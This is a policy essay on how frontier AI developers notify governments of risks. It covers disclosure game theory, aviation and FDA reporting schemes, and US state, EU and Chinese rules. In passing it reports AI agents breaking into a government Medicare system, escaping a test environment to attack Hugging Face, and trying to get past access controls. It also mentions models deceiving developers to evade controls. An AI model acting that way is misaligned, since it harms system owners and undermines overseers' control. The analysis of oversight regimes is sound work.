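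The police did nothing because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had not broken any current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for the breach, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called minor. The government had severely criticised OpenAI, which had supplied everything the government knew about the breach.

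In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including a new AI safety regulator and compulsory incident reports by set deadlines, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. The review also proposed a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model causing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, companies can still choose whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

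OpenAI supports compulsory reporting, which Kwon said would set clear expectations. A deadline could have shortened the 29 days, and an official contact point could have shortened the nine that followed. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days much if the deadline ran only from when the company discovered the breach. A developer could also avoid the duty to report by not searching its old records. The protection for prompt reports removes part of that temptation, but OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it chose to search, and the search was costing it half a million dollars a day.

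## Why companies notify, and why they hold back

OpenAI got mostly criticism for reporting the Medicare breach. Developers still tell governments about their models where no law requires it, partly for commercial reasons.

### What a company can gain

In the hospital case, the company needs the software's maker and the hospitals to make the repairs, and CISA knows both better than an AI developer does. If attackers use the model against hospitals in June, the company will get much of the blame, so it has a selfish reason to want the repairs done.

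*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, suggests that a warning alone may not help defenders much. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its announcement, so defenders used to gain time by choosing when to announce it. If AI makes finding flaws take almost no effort, attackers will find them anyway, and defenders can get ahead only by having a newer model. By this argument, the company helps hospitals most by giving defenders early access to the model, and notification is useful mainly for arranging that access.

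Notification can also lead to sales. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that has already tested a model probably needs less persuading to buy it. OpenAI's reported briefings to Five Eyes officials were partly a sales pitch. The memorandum also directs agencies to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology, which matters to a developer worried about theft.

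A developer can tell other customers that the government has examined its model, which sounds reassuring even if nobody publishes the results.

Companies may also hope to avoid stricter law. The Congressional Research Service lists whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release as a question for Congress. Every developer benefits if Congress leaves the industry alone, so each might prefer to let the others cooperate. But there are only a few frontier developers, and one refusal could be enough to bring in a law for all of them. Anthropic has asked for a statutory power to block unsafe releases and OpenAI supports compulsory incident reports, so the hope of avoiding stricter law explains less than it seems to.

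### What it can lose

A notification takes little time to send, but the agency may then ask for a delay. A delay is expensive for a company whose model may be the best on the market for only a few months.

Companies also worry about leaks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, think that companies can give a government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government keeps it secure. They also point out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so reporting it adds little work.

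Lawyers may worry more about liability. If a hospital sued after an attack in June, the 10 May notification would show that the company had known about the danger three weeks before the release. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to reduce liability, because outside verification against common standards lets a company demonstrate good practice. Both effects are plausible, since reporting a danger strengthens the company's defence if it then deals with the danger, but gives the hospital useful evidence if it changes nothing.

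The June export order probably made companies more afraid of restrictions, since telling officials about Fable 5 had not protected Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider how the suspension affects industry compliance. The suspension could make companies less candid with officials, but Anthropic would not obviously have been safer if it had said less, because the finding that started the crisis came from Amazon.

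### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that an agency relying on voluntary disclosure can still infer bad news from a company's silence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator. The firm can withhold facts but cannot falsify them, disclosure costs it nothing, and the regulator can tell when it is withholding something. Under these conditions, the regulator assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the firm does best by disclosing everything.

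Suppose, for example, that an AI model's risk is equally likely to be at any level from 1 to 5, and that a company's loss equals the level the agency believes its model is at. If every company stays silent, the agency assumes the average, which is 3. Companies at levels 1 and 2 can then reduce their losses by showing their test results. Once they do, the agency knows that any silent company is at level 3, 4 or 5, so it raises its estimate to 4, and companies at level 3 disclose too. The estimate then rises to 4.5, companies at level 4 disclose, and any company that is still silent must be at level 5.

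Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Officials in a one-hour briefing are in much the same position, but they need to know how many tests the company ran. If they know it ran 40 and they see five results, they should assume that the other 35 are no more reassuring than the worst of the five.

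### When a company can safely stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the argument fails if disclosure is costly. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) sets out the reasoning for a manager who wants a high share price. Applied to risk, this reasoning implies that a company discloses only if its own risk plus the cost of disclosing is lower than the average risk of the companies that stay silent.

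The table gives each company's losses if disclosing costs 1.2.

| Risk level | Loss if it discloses | Loss if it stays silent | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4 | Discloses |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4 | Discloses |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4 | Stays silent |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4 | Stays silent |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4 | Stays silent |

The agency assumes that a silent company's model is at level 4, the average of levels 3, 4 and 5. This is right on average, but the agency cannot distinguish a level 3 model from a level 5 one, and the companies it most needs to hear from are among those that stay silent.

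If the cost fell to 0.8, for example because the agency offered better confidentiality, level 3 would lose only 3.8 by disclosing, so it would disclose. The outcome also depends on what the agency infers from silence. Suppose the cost is still 1.2 but the agency takes silence to mean 4.5. Level 3 would then disclose, because it would lose 4.2 by disclosing and 4.5 by staying silent. Only levels 4 and 5 would stay silent, so the agency's estimate of 4.5 would be correct. Both outcomes are therefore stable for the same five companies, but one more company discloses when the agency is more suspicious.

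Better tests should also encourage companies to notify. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later finding that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Inconclusive safety tests therefore make it easier for a company to say nothing, as well as telling it less.

A company can also safely stay silent if the agency doesn't know whether there is anything to tell. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One explanation, in Jiang's account, is that outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

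Suppose again that disclosure is free, and that there are ten companies. Five have never tested their models for hacking ability, so they have nothing to disclose. Their average risk is 3. The other five have tested, and their risk levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The companies at levels 1 to 3 disclose. The seven silent companies then have an average risk of about 3.4, so those at levels 4 and 5 look less risky by staying silent. If only a tenth of companies had skipped the tests, the silent companies would look risky enough that those at level 4 would disclose too.

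Agencies cannot be sure whether an AI developer has a result to report. Most of the frontier safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored very low on committing to regular tests, so a developer that reports nothing may not have run any. An agency may not even know that a model exists, as with the unreleased model behind the Medicare breach. The regular reports that Kolt and colleagues proposed would help even if most contained nothing important, because officials would notice when one was missing.

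In Jiang's account, firms also disclose less when outsiders expect them to be doing well, because outsiders then interpret their silence more kindly. A developer with a good safety reputation may therefore find it easier to withhold a bad result. Firms are also more likely, on this account, to release bad news when similar news comes from somewhere else. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed breaches within two weeks of Hugging Face's account of the July attack. The timing fits the theory, but Anthropic may have had nothing to disclose until the news prompted it to search its records.

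Companies can make it less likely that news of a problem will come from outsiders. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that developers discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for this research.

### Why Mythos does not fit

In April 2026 Anthropic publicly announced how dangerous Mythos could be. In the table's example, a company in that position loses 6.2 if it discloses and 4 if it doesn't, so it would disclose only if it gained more than 2.2 from something the example leaves out.

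There are several possible explanations. Anthropic had already decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, so bad news could not lose it many sales. The model's skill at finding software flaws made it dangerous, but was also its main attraction for organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own software. In the example, a higher level can only hurt the company, but real companies also have investors, recruits and customers, who may be impressed by an announcement that worries a regulator.

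The example also assumes that the company's loss depends only on what the agency believes. If attackers used a level 5 model to shut down a hospital, the company in the table would lose nothing extra. A real company could face lawsuits and public anger, and both would probably be worse if it had known about the danger and not told anyone. The example also leaves out the possibility that some of Anthropic's executives wanted to protect people.

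Other omissions make the example too optimistic. It sets the burden of disclosure at 1.2 for every company, but an agency is much more likely to ask for a delay when the news is bad, so the burden should be greater for companies with the most dangerous models. It also assumes the risk stays the same before a company reports it. A company that finds a level 5 problem can spend a month on safeguards and then report a level 3 model, which is a good outcome if the safeguards work. If they don't, the level 5 problem remains and the agency hasn't been told about it.

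### Briefings that an agency cannot check

Grossman and Milgrom assume that a company cannot lie about what it discloses, but an agency often can't check what a company says in a briefing. Economists call statements "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to make and the listener can't verify them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will in effect report only a range, such as "low" or "high". In their theory, the listener generally learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

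Suppose CISA advises hospitals to wait one week for each level of risk before using a new model. The company agrees that riskier models call for longer waits, but always wants a somewhat shorter wait than CISA does. Each side wants the advice to be as close as possible to its own preference. If CISA is unsure of the risk level, it advises the average wait for the levels it thinks possible.

| How much shorter a wait the company wants | What CISA can learn from the briefing |
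|---|---|
| 3 days | The exact level |
| 1 week | Only whether the level is 5 |
| 2 weeks | Nothing |

In the middle row, a company at level 5 wants a wait of four weeks. If CISA believed exact figures, the company would claim to be at level 4, so CISA can't believe them. It can still believe an admission of level 5. The company gets five weeks if it admits being at level 5 and 2.5 weeks, the average for levels 1 to 4, if it denies it. Five weeks is closer to the four it wants, so it tells the truth. In the last row, the same company wants only three weeks, so it prefers the 2.5 that come with a denial. Every company then denies being at level 5, and CISA learns nothing from the denial. On a continuous scale of risk, even a three-day difference between the waits that the company and CISA want would make the report less precise.

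According to *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), no information gets through when a company wants the same outcome whatever the truth is. A developer that wants no warning to hospitals at any level of risk, for example, would give the same reassuring briefing every time.

In the example, an admission of danger is believable because it goes against the company's interest. It is less clear that Anthropic's alarming claims about Mythos went against its own. If Anthropic expected to gain from looking powerful, officials should have been more sceptical of those claims than of its reassuring ones. They did not have to rely on the company's word for long, because UK AISI tested the model.

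*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a range, and real briefings fall somewhere between them. Knowingly lying to US officials about something important can be a crime, and an employee might expose the lie. Being vague is much safer. A company can truthfully report that it has seen no evidence of attacks on backup servers if nobody has tested one. Hands-on testing makes a notification easier to verify, which helps most when the company and the agency want different things.

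### NASA's confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between a pilot and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

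In April 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The FAA regulates aviation and helps pay for the scheme, but the reports go to NASA. FAA Safety Briefing (2010), the regulator's own magazine, explains that NASA is a third party without regulatory power, so people who file reports can trust it to remove their names before passing anything on.

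Reporters also get partial immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

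The FAA also may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, and afterwards they remove all identifying details and destroy the original. NASA cannot order anybody to fix a problem, but it sends alerts to organisations that can, and had issued 7,436 by the end of 2023. After a 2023 alert, an airport representative in Los Angeles promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that nobody would mistake closed pavement for part of the taxiway.

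The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and it has received more than two million in total. These figures show that people are willing to report, but they don't measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

The scheme is good evidence that an agency without authority can get bad news and act on it. But frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that make the scheme work. An anonymous pilot's report could have come from any of thousands of pilots, whereas an anonymous report about a model that broke out of its test environment would point to one of a handful of companies. Most AI notifications also come from companies rather than individuals. An engineer who reported a danger alone might have little protection, because existing whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company may break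 no law when it releases a model in violation of its own safety policy.

Immunity is also harder to offer in AI than in aviation. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but CAISI cannot promise that its parent, the Commerce Department, will take no action against a developer's model. In aviation, NASA collects the reports so that the agency receiving them is separate from the one that can penalize the people who file them.

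The aviation rules would fit incidents better than releases, since a company releases a model on purpose. The failed attempts by OpenAI's agents to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare resemble the near misses reported to NASA. The Medicare break-in is closer to an accident, which the aviation scheme excludes.

### The FDA's consultations on engineered plants

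The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a voluntary scheme that is closer to a pre-release review. A company that has developed a genetically engineered plant can consult the agency before anyone sells food made from it. The developer does the safety studies and submits the data, which the FDA evaluates before replying by letter, according to Agriculture in the Classroom's *New Plant Variety Background*. The seed trade association ASTA (2026) notes that the FDA is not expected to carry out an exhaustive review.

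The FDA completed its first voluntary consultation on plant biotechnology in 1994. Its *Consultation Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* reports that developers "routinely participate" before bringing a new engineered plant to market. By April 2019 the agency had assisted with 184 consultations, according to Daily Intake's *FDA encourages participation in voluntary plant biotechnology consultation program and revises guidance* (2019). The total does not include products that skipped the process, so the claim of routine participation rests mainly on the FDA's own account.

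FDA also holds voluntary meetings about some genome-edited plants, in which developers explain what they have done to make the food safe and lawful. FDA's *Premarket Meetings Regarding Food from Genome Edited Plants* states that such a meeting, unlike a completed consultation, is not intended as an FDA evaluation of the developer's safety assessment. AI agencies could usefully draw a similar distinction, because a developer that has only briefed officials can easily lead customers to think the government has checked its model.

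Plant developers have a strong legal reason to consult the FDA. If a plant contains an added substance that is not generally recognised as safe, the FDA must approve the substance before anyone sells the food. A consultation helps a developer find out whether its product needs approval before spending money on a launch. Consultation is voluntary, but the FDA can block sales, and the main test it applies is public. The US government has shown that it can also take an AI model off the market, but developers cannot look up what would make it do so.

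The FDA also publishes an inventory of completed consultations (*New Plant Variety Regulatory Information*). A food company can see that a new soybean is missing from the list and ask why. Milgrom's argument requires roughly this condition, that outsiders can notice when a company stays silent. CAISI publishes only the total number of its evaluations, so a customer who hears nothing about a model can't tell whether the developer refused a test or the agency never asked for one.

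Consultation is also easier for plants than for AI models. A new crop takes years to develop, so a few months of consultation add only a small fraction to that time. The plant that goes on sale is much the same as the one described in the data, while an AI developer may change a model's safeguards a week after the agency has finished testing them.

### Developers that nobody hears from

Bommasani and colleagues named eight developers' models as noteworthy examples of the frontier in March 2025. CAISI's testing agreements are the main American channel for companies to inform the government, and by May 2026 it had agreements with four of the eight. It had announced none with Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Tencent. The frontier has moved since March 2025, and companies can also inform governments without an agreement. Meta, for example, met officials about the voluntary framework in August.

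The three Chinese companies have few of the motives that lead American developers to notify the US government. They can hardly expect to sell to US national security agencies, and good relations with CAISI would not protect them from a Congress that distrusts them. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could also give the government a reason to impose new restrictions. American agencies can usually hope only to test these companies' models once they are available.

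A smaller American developer may hold back for more mundane reasons. It may have no staff who deal with the government and no secure way to share a model, or it may not have tested for dangerous abilities at all. An agency could keep a list of companies with enough computing power to train a frontier model and contact those that have not notified it.

It is harder to predict whether developers of open-weight models will notify governments. According to Bommasani and colleagues, they are on average more transparent than closed developers, especially about how they build their models. But a developer that publishes its training methods may still not warn an agency about an attack. Notifying may also be riskier for open developers. Nobody can recall an open model, so the agency may advise them not to release the weights at all.

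After release, an open developer often doesn't know who is using its model or for what, so it couldn't report much misuse even if it wanted to. Bommasani and colleagues suggest turning to the sites that host models for download, which can count downloads and could regularly publish adoption figures. Such a site could tell an agency how widely a dangerous model had spread, but by then thousands of people might have their own copies.

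## How compulsory reporting and approval regimes differ

A law can require reports from developers that would never volunteer information, provided they do business where it applies. But these reports may come late, because several current laws require them mainly after something has gone wrong or once a model is on sale.

### Laws that compel reports but cannot stop a release

Executive Order 14110 came closest to compulsory early warning in the United States. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological data. Companies had to disclose current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and the model's red-team test results.

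In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Under the Defense Production Act, a company or official who wilfully refused to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Officials would have known about the hospital company's model before the company finished training it. However, a company could wait three months to report a finding it made just after a quarterly report, so this one might have reported its April discovery in July, a month after the release.

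California and New York have since passed their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply to developers that exceed the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that New York's governor obtained changes that made the two laws more similar. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the final amendment became law in March 2026.

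| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

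In California, developers have 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety body about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

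Illinois passed SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as based on the California and New York laws, with the same duties to publish safety information and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, and large developers pay part of the cost. From 2028, these developers will also need an independent compliance audit every year, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. This goes further than California and New York, where officials mostly review companies' own reports.

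No reporting duty in California or New York would clearly have required the hospital company to notify anyone on 10 May. Nobody had been hurt, so its finding was not an incident. California might have received the finding in a quarterly summary, but only if the company considered it a catastrophic risk from its own use of the model. The report on the model would have come out with the model on 1 June.

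The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million fine. A lawsuit by the attorney general would hurt the company's reputation more than its finances.

### Deadlines and the incidents of 2026

In theory, a deadline would have helped in the Medicare case. The table applies the two state deadlines to that break-in and to the Hugging Face attack.

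| Incident | Developer knew | New York's 72 hours | California's 15 days | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics | By 12 August | 15 August | 27 August | Told the victim on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August | Told the victim on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI would have missed both Medicare deadlines, one of them by almost four weeks. But the state laws probably would not have applied to the break-in, even if New York's had already been in force. California's law targets catastrophic risks, which METR (2026) summarises as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under that law, stealing model weights or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An agent that breaks into a government website without hurting anyone meets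 neither test.

A third possibility is that a model deceived its own developer to get around controls. California excludes deception during evaluations designed to provoke it, and requires the deception to show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI could make a good case that the Medicare agent's behaviour did not qualify. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, which would then have had to tell the Australians.

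The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, has a broader definition that lists "loss of control" as an incident without mentioning death or injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same week, has a narrower definition that covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would apparently not cover that attack because it began in a test of an unreleased model.

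The narrow definitions have a reasonable purpose, because safety teams deliberately provoke bad behaviour thousands of times and no agency wants a report each time. But they treat every test as harmless, and the incidents of 2026 showed that a test can do real damage when the agent gets out of the test environment. A better rule would make reporting depend on whether the model had affected anybody else's systems.

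### The European Union: notice first, powers afterwards

The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so the notice can arrive months before a release. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

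The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives exact deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
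- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious breach, the five-day deadline would have been 25 July. The Commission had received a briefing by about 1 August. It is debatable whether the duty applies to a model that OpenAI had not put on the market, and the Commission could not yet enforce it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and require changes. It can require new safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

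The Commission can use these powers to block a model, but a developer that has sent its notice does not have to wait for approval before releasing it. In the hospital case, the Commission might have known since the previous autumn that the model was coming, and a company that had signed the code would normally give the Commission a detailed risk report by launch. The company could still release the model on 1 June. If the AI Office's tests went badly two weeks later, the Commission would have to act against a model that people were already using.

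This order of events is workable for a closed model because the developer can switch it off. Withdrawing an open model would stop the developer from distributing it but would not remove copies people have already downloaded. The Commission's early notice is most valuable for open models, since it gives officials time to raise concerns before the weights are public, though the developer may ignore them.

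Few countries have even the reporting part of such a regime. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the China-based World Internet Conference. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

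### China's filing of generative AI services

China's August 2023 rules require a provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most general chatbots. The authorities examine each filing, and a provider is not supposed to launch until they accept it.

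The provider first applies to its provincial internet regulator. It submits the results of its own safety assessment, its lists of blocked keywords and its test questions, and usually gives officials an account to try the model. The provincial office passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator, which publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had done so.

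A technical standard describes what the provider should test. The model should refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a list it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. In another test, at least 90% of sampled answers have to be acceptable.

American agencies have published nothing so concrete, but most of the 31 risks in the standard concern what the model writes, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking hospitals. The process shows that a government can examine hundreds of services before launch, but not that anyone knows how to run a similar review for hacking or biological weapons.

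The rules also cover only services offered to the public. A company can train a model and use it internally without filing, so an incident like the Medicare break-in could happen long before the regulator looked at the model.

### What a veto requires

American drug approval law and the law governing CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, both let the government block what it reviews, but they differ in almost every other way.

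| | Drug approval | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | The drug is safe, and there is "substantial evidence" that it works | "Credible evidence" that the foreign investor might threaten national security |
| Who has to show it | The manufacturer | The government |
| Time limit | A target of ten months for most new drugs, or six for priority cases | 45 days of review, 45 of investigation, and 15 for the president |
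| Reasons | A letter listing what is wrong with the application | The unclassified evidence |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | Courts can review the procedure, but not the president's findings |

The burden of proof determines the outcome when a model's safety is uncertain. Suppose the agency and the hospital company have both tested the model, and neither can tell whether attackers will get past its safeguards. If the company has to prove that the model is safe, the model stays off the market, but if the government has to prove that it is dangerous, the company releases it on 1 June. Evaluators of frontier models are often uncertain, so who bears the burden of proof could matter more than anything else in a statute.

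A company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects, but it needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. The looser rule for trials makes sense because a trial exposes only a few hundred people to the drug and doctors can stop it. An AI law could likewise apply the looser rule to a preview for a small group of customers and require approval for a general release.

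Deadlines in approval regimes can be extended in practice. When the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) runs out of time, it often lets the parties withdraw and resubmit their filing, which restarts the clock. They usually agree because the alternative is a recommendation that the president block the deal. An AI developer in a hurry for approval would face much the same choice.

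The right to reasons in CFIUS cases comes from a 2014 federal appeals court ruling. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon in 2012 without first notifying the committee, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court ruled that the government should have told Ralls what unclassified evidence it was relying on and let the company respond. It did not question the president's judgement about national security. Anthropic, which received no details with the letter of June 2026, might have relied on this ruling if it had sued.

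### The regimes compared

The table compares these regimes with voluntary notification as US developers practise it. "Accountability" refers to whether anyone can challenge a decision.

| Regime | Coverage | Verification | Speed | Secrecy | Accountability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary notification | Developers that agree | CAISI can test the model | No deadline to notify; up to 30 days of access under order 14409 | Results mostly secret | No formal decision to challenge | Advice and warnings |
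| Order 14110 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Officials read the company's results | Quarterly, as proposed | Reports confidential | Prosecutors would have to go to court | Penalties for not reporting |
| California, New York, Illinois | Mostly large developers | Audits in Illinois from 2028 | 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California | Frameworks public, incident reports largely confidential | The attorney general has to sue in California and New York | Fines |
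| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can test | Two weeks for notice | Mostly confidential | EU courts | Fines, restriction, withdrawal |
| China's filing | Public services that could sway opinion | Regulators try the model | Before launch | List of accepted services public | Little public explanation of refusals | No launch; suspension |
| Drug approval | Every new drug | The FDA reviews the company's trials | About ten months | Approvals and their reasons public | Hearing and appeal | No sale; withdrawal |
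| CFIUS | Certain foreign investments | The government investigates | About 105 days | Confidential | Limited court review | Conditions, a block or a forced sale |

Voluntary notification can allow better verification than compulsory reporting. CAISI can test a model with its safeguards removed, while officials who received reports under Executive Order 14110 would have had to rely on the company's own tests. But voluntary notification has much weaker coverage, because companies can decline to take part, and it produces no formal decision that a company or the public could challenge.

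### The case for a statutory veto

A company can ignore advice even when the stakes are highest. If the hospital company refuses to wait for the patch, CISA can warn hospitals, but it cannot give them more time. If the model is open, the company also cannot reverse its decision. Representative Don Beyer made a related complaint about order 14409, saying in a statement from his office that the order creates ways to find risks but no procedures for responding to them.

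In June the government responded without a new law. It took Fable 5 off the market in an afternoon and persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But a developer with no foreign customers and no government contracts would have less to fear from such pressure, and a court might reject the next export order. The June events also gave companies their own reason to want a statute. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that the government issued its order before the testing process under order 14409 could have begun, which made the government's future conduct even harder to predict.

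A statute could limit a power that officials already exercise informally. It could also make clearance valuable by protecting cleared models from later interference. A deal that CFIUS has cleared is largely safe from such interference, whereas Anthropic's launch faced it within a week. The protection could never be complete, because someone may find a new way around a model's safeguards the day after clearance. A sensible law would let the government reopen the case, as it can with a drug that turns out to be harmful.

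A veto would also help a developer that wants to wait but fears losing customers to one that doesn't. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding government standards in a joint letter, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Foreign competitors would also have to wait if they wanted to sell in the United States, but Americans could still download an open model released abroad.

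### Delay, capture, weak tests and politics

Delay is the most immediate drawback. If a model is the best on the market for six months, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time. Delay also hurts defenders, since a hospital's technicians cannot use the new model to look for security flaws while officials examine it. A law could reduce the harm by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5 after 26 June. It could also let the developer release the model if the agency missed its deadline. That would protect companies from slow officials, but Congress could then easily weaken the law by underfunding the agency.

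A second objection is that the industry would capture the regulator. The largest developers can afford the lawyers and secure facilities that approval requires, and they employ most of the people who know how to run the tests. They might come to favor a system that keeps smaller competitors out. Revenue thresholds such as California's partly address this by exempting most small companies. CAISI also already depends on developers for access and, under Anthropic's June commitments, for computing power. The authority to demand access to a model would make an agency less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

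The quality of the tests is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". An agency with a veto would base binding decisions on those methods.

Suppose that developers want to release 20 frontier models in a year and that one of them is too dangerous to release. Suppose also that a test fails a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the agency blocked every model that failed, it would block an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70% of the models it blocked would be safe.

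The agency could retest every model that fails, using a second test of the same quality, and block only those that fail both. If the two tests' errors were independent, the agency would block only 0.19 safe models a year, and about 23% of blocked models would be safe. But the chance of letting the dangerous model through would rise from 20% to 36%. In practice, the two tests would probably share some errors, so the second would clear fewer of the safe models.

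A false alarm does much less harm if the agency can only give advice, because the company can look at the evidence and disagree. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every release, but it is less persuasive against an emergency power that officials would use only when the evidence was unusually strong. Supporters of these powers can also reply that nobody will invest in good tests until something depends on them. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), prefers to start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Starting there is compatible with adding a veto later, since reports and audits would supply some of the evidence the veto would need.

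Finally, a president could use the power against companies he dislikes. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025 after CFIUS failed to agree on the risks. Five months later President Trump allowed it on conditions that included a "golden share", which gave the government a say in the company's decisions. The deal was much the same both times, and the courts would not have reviewed either president's findings on national security.

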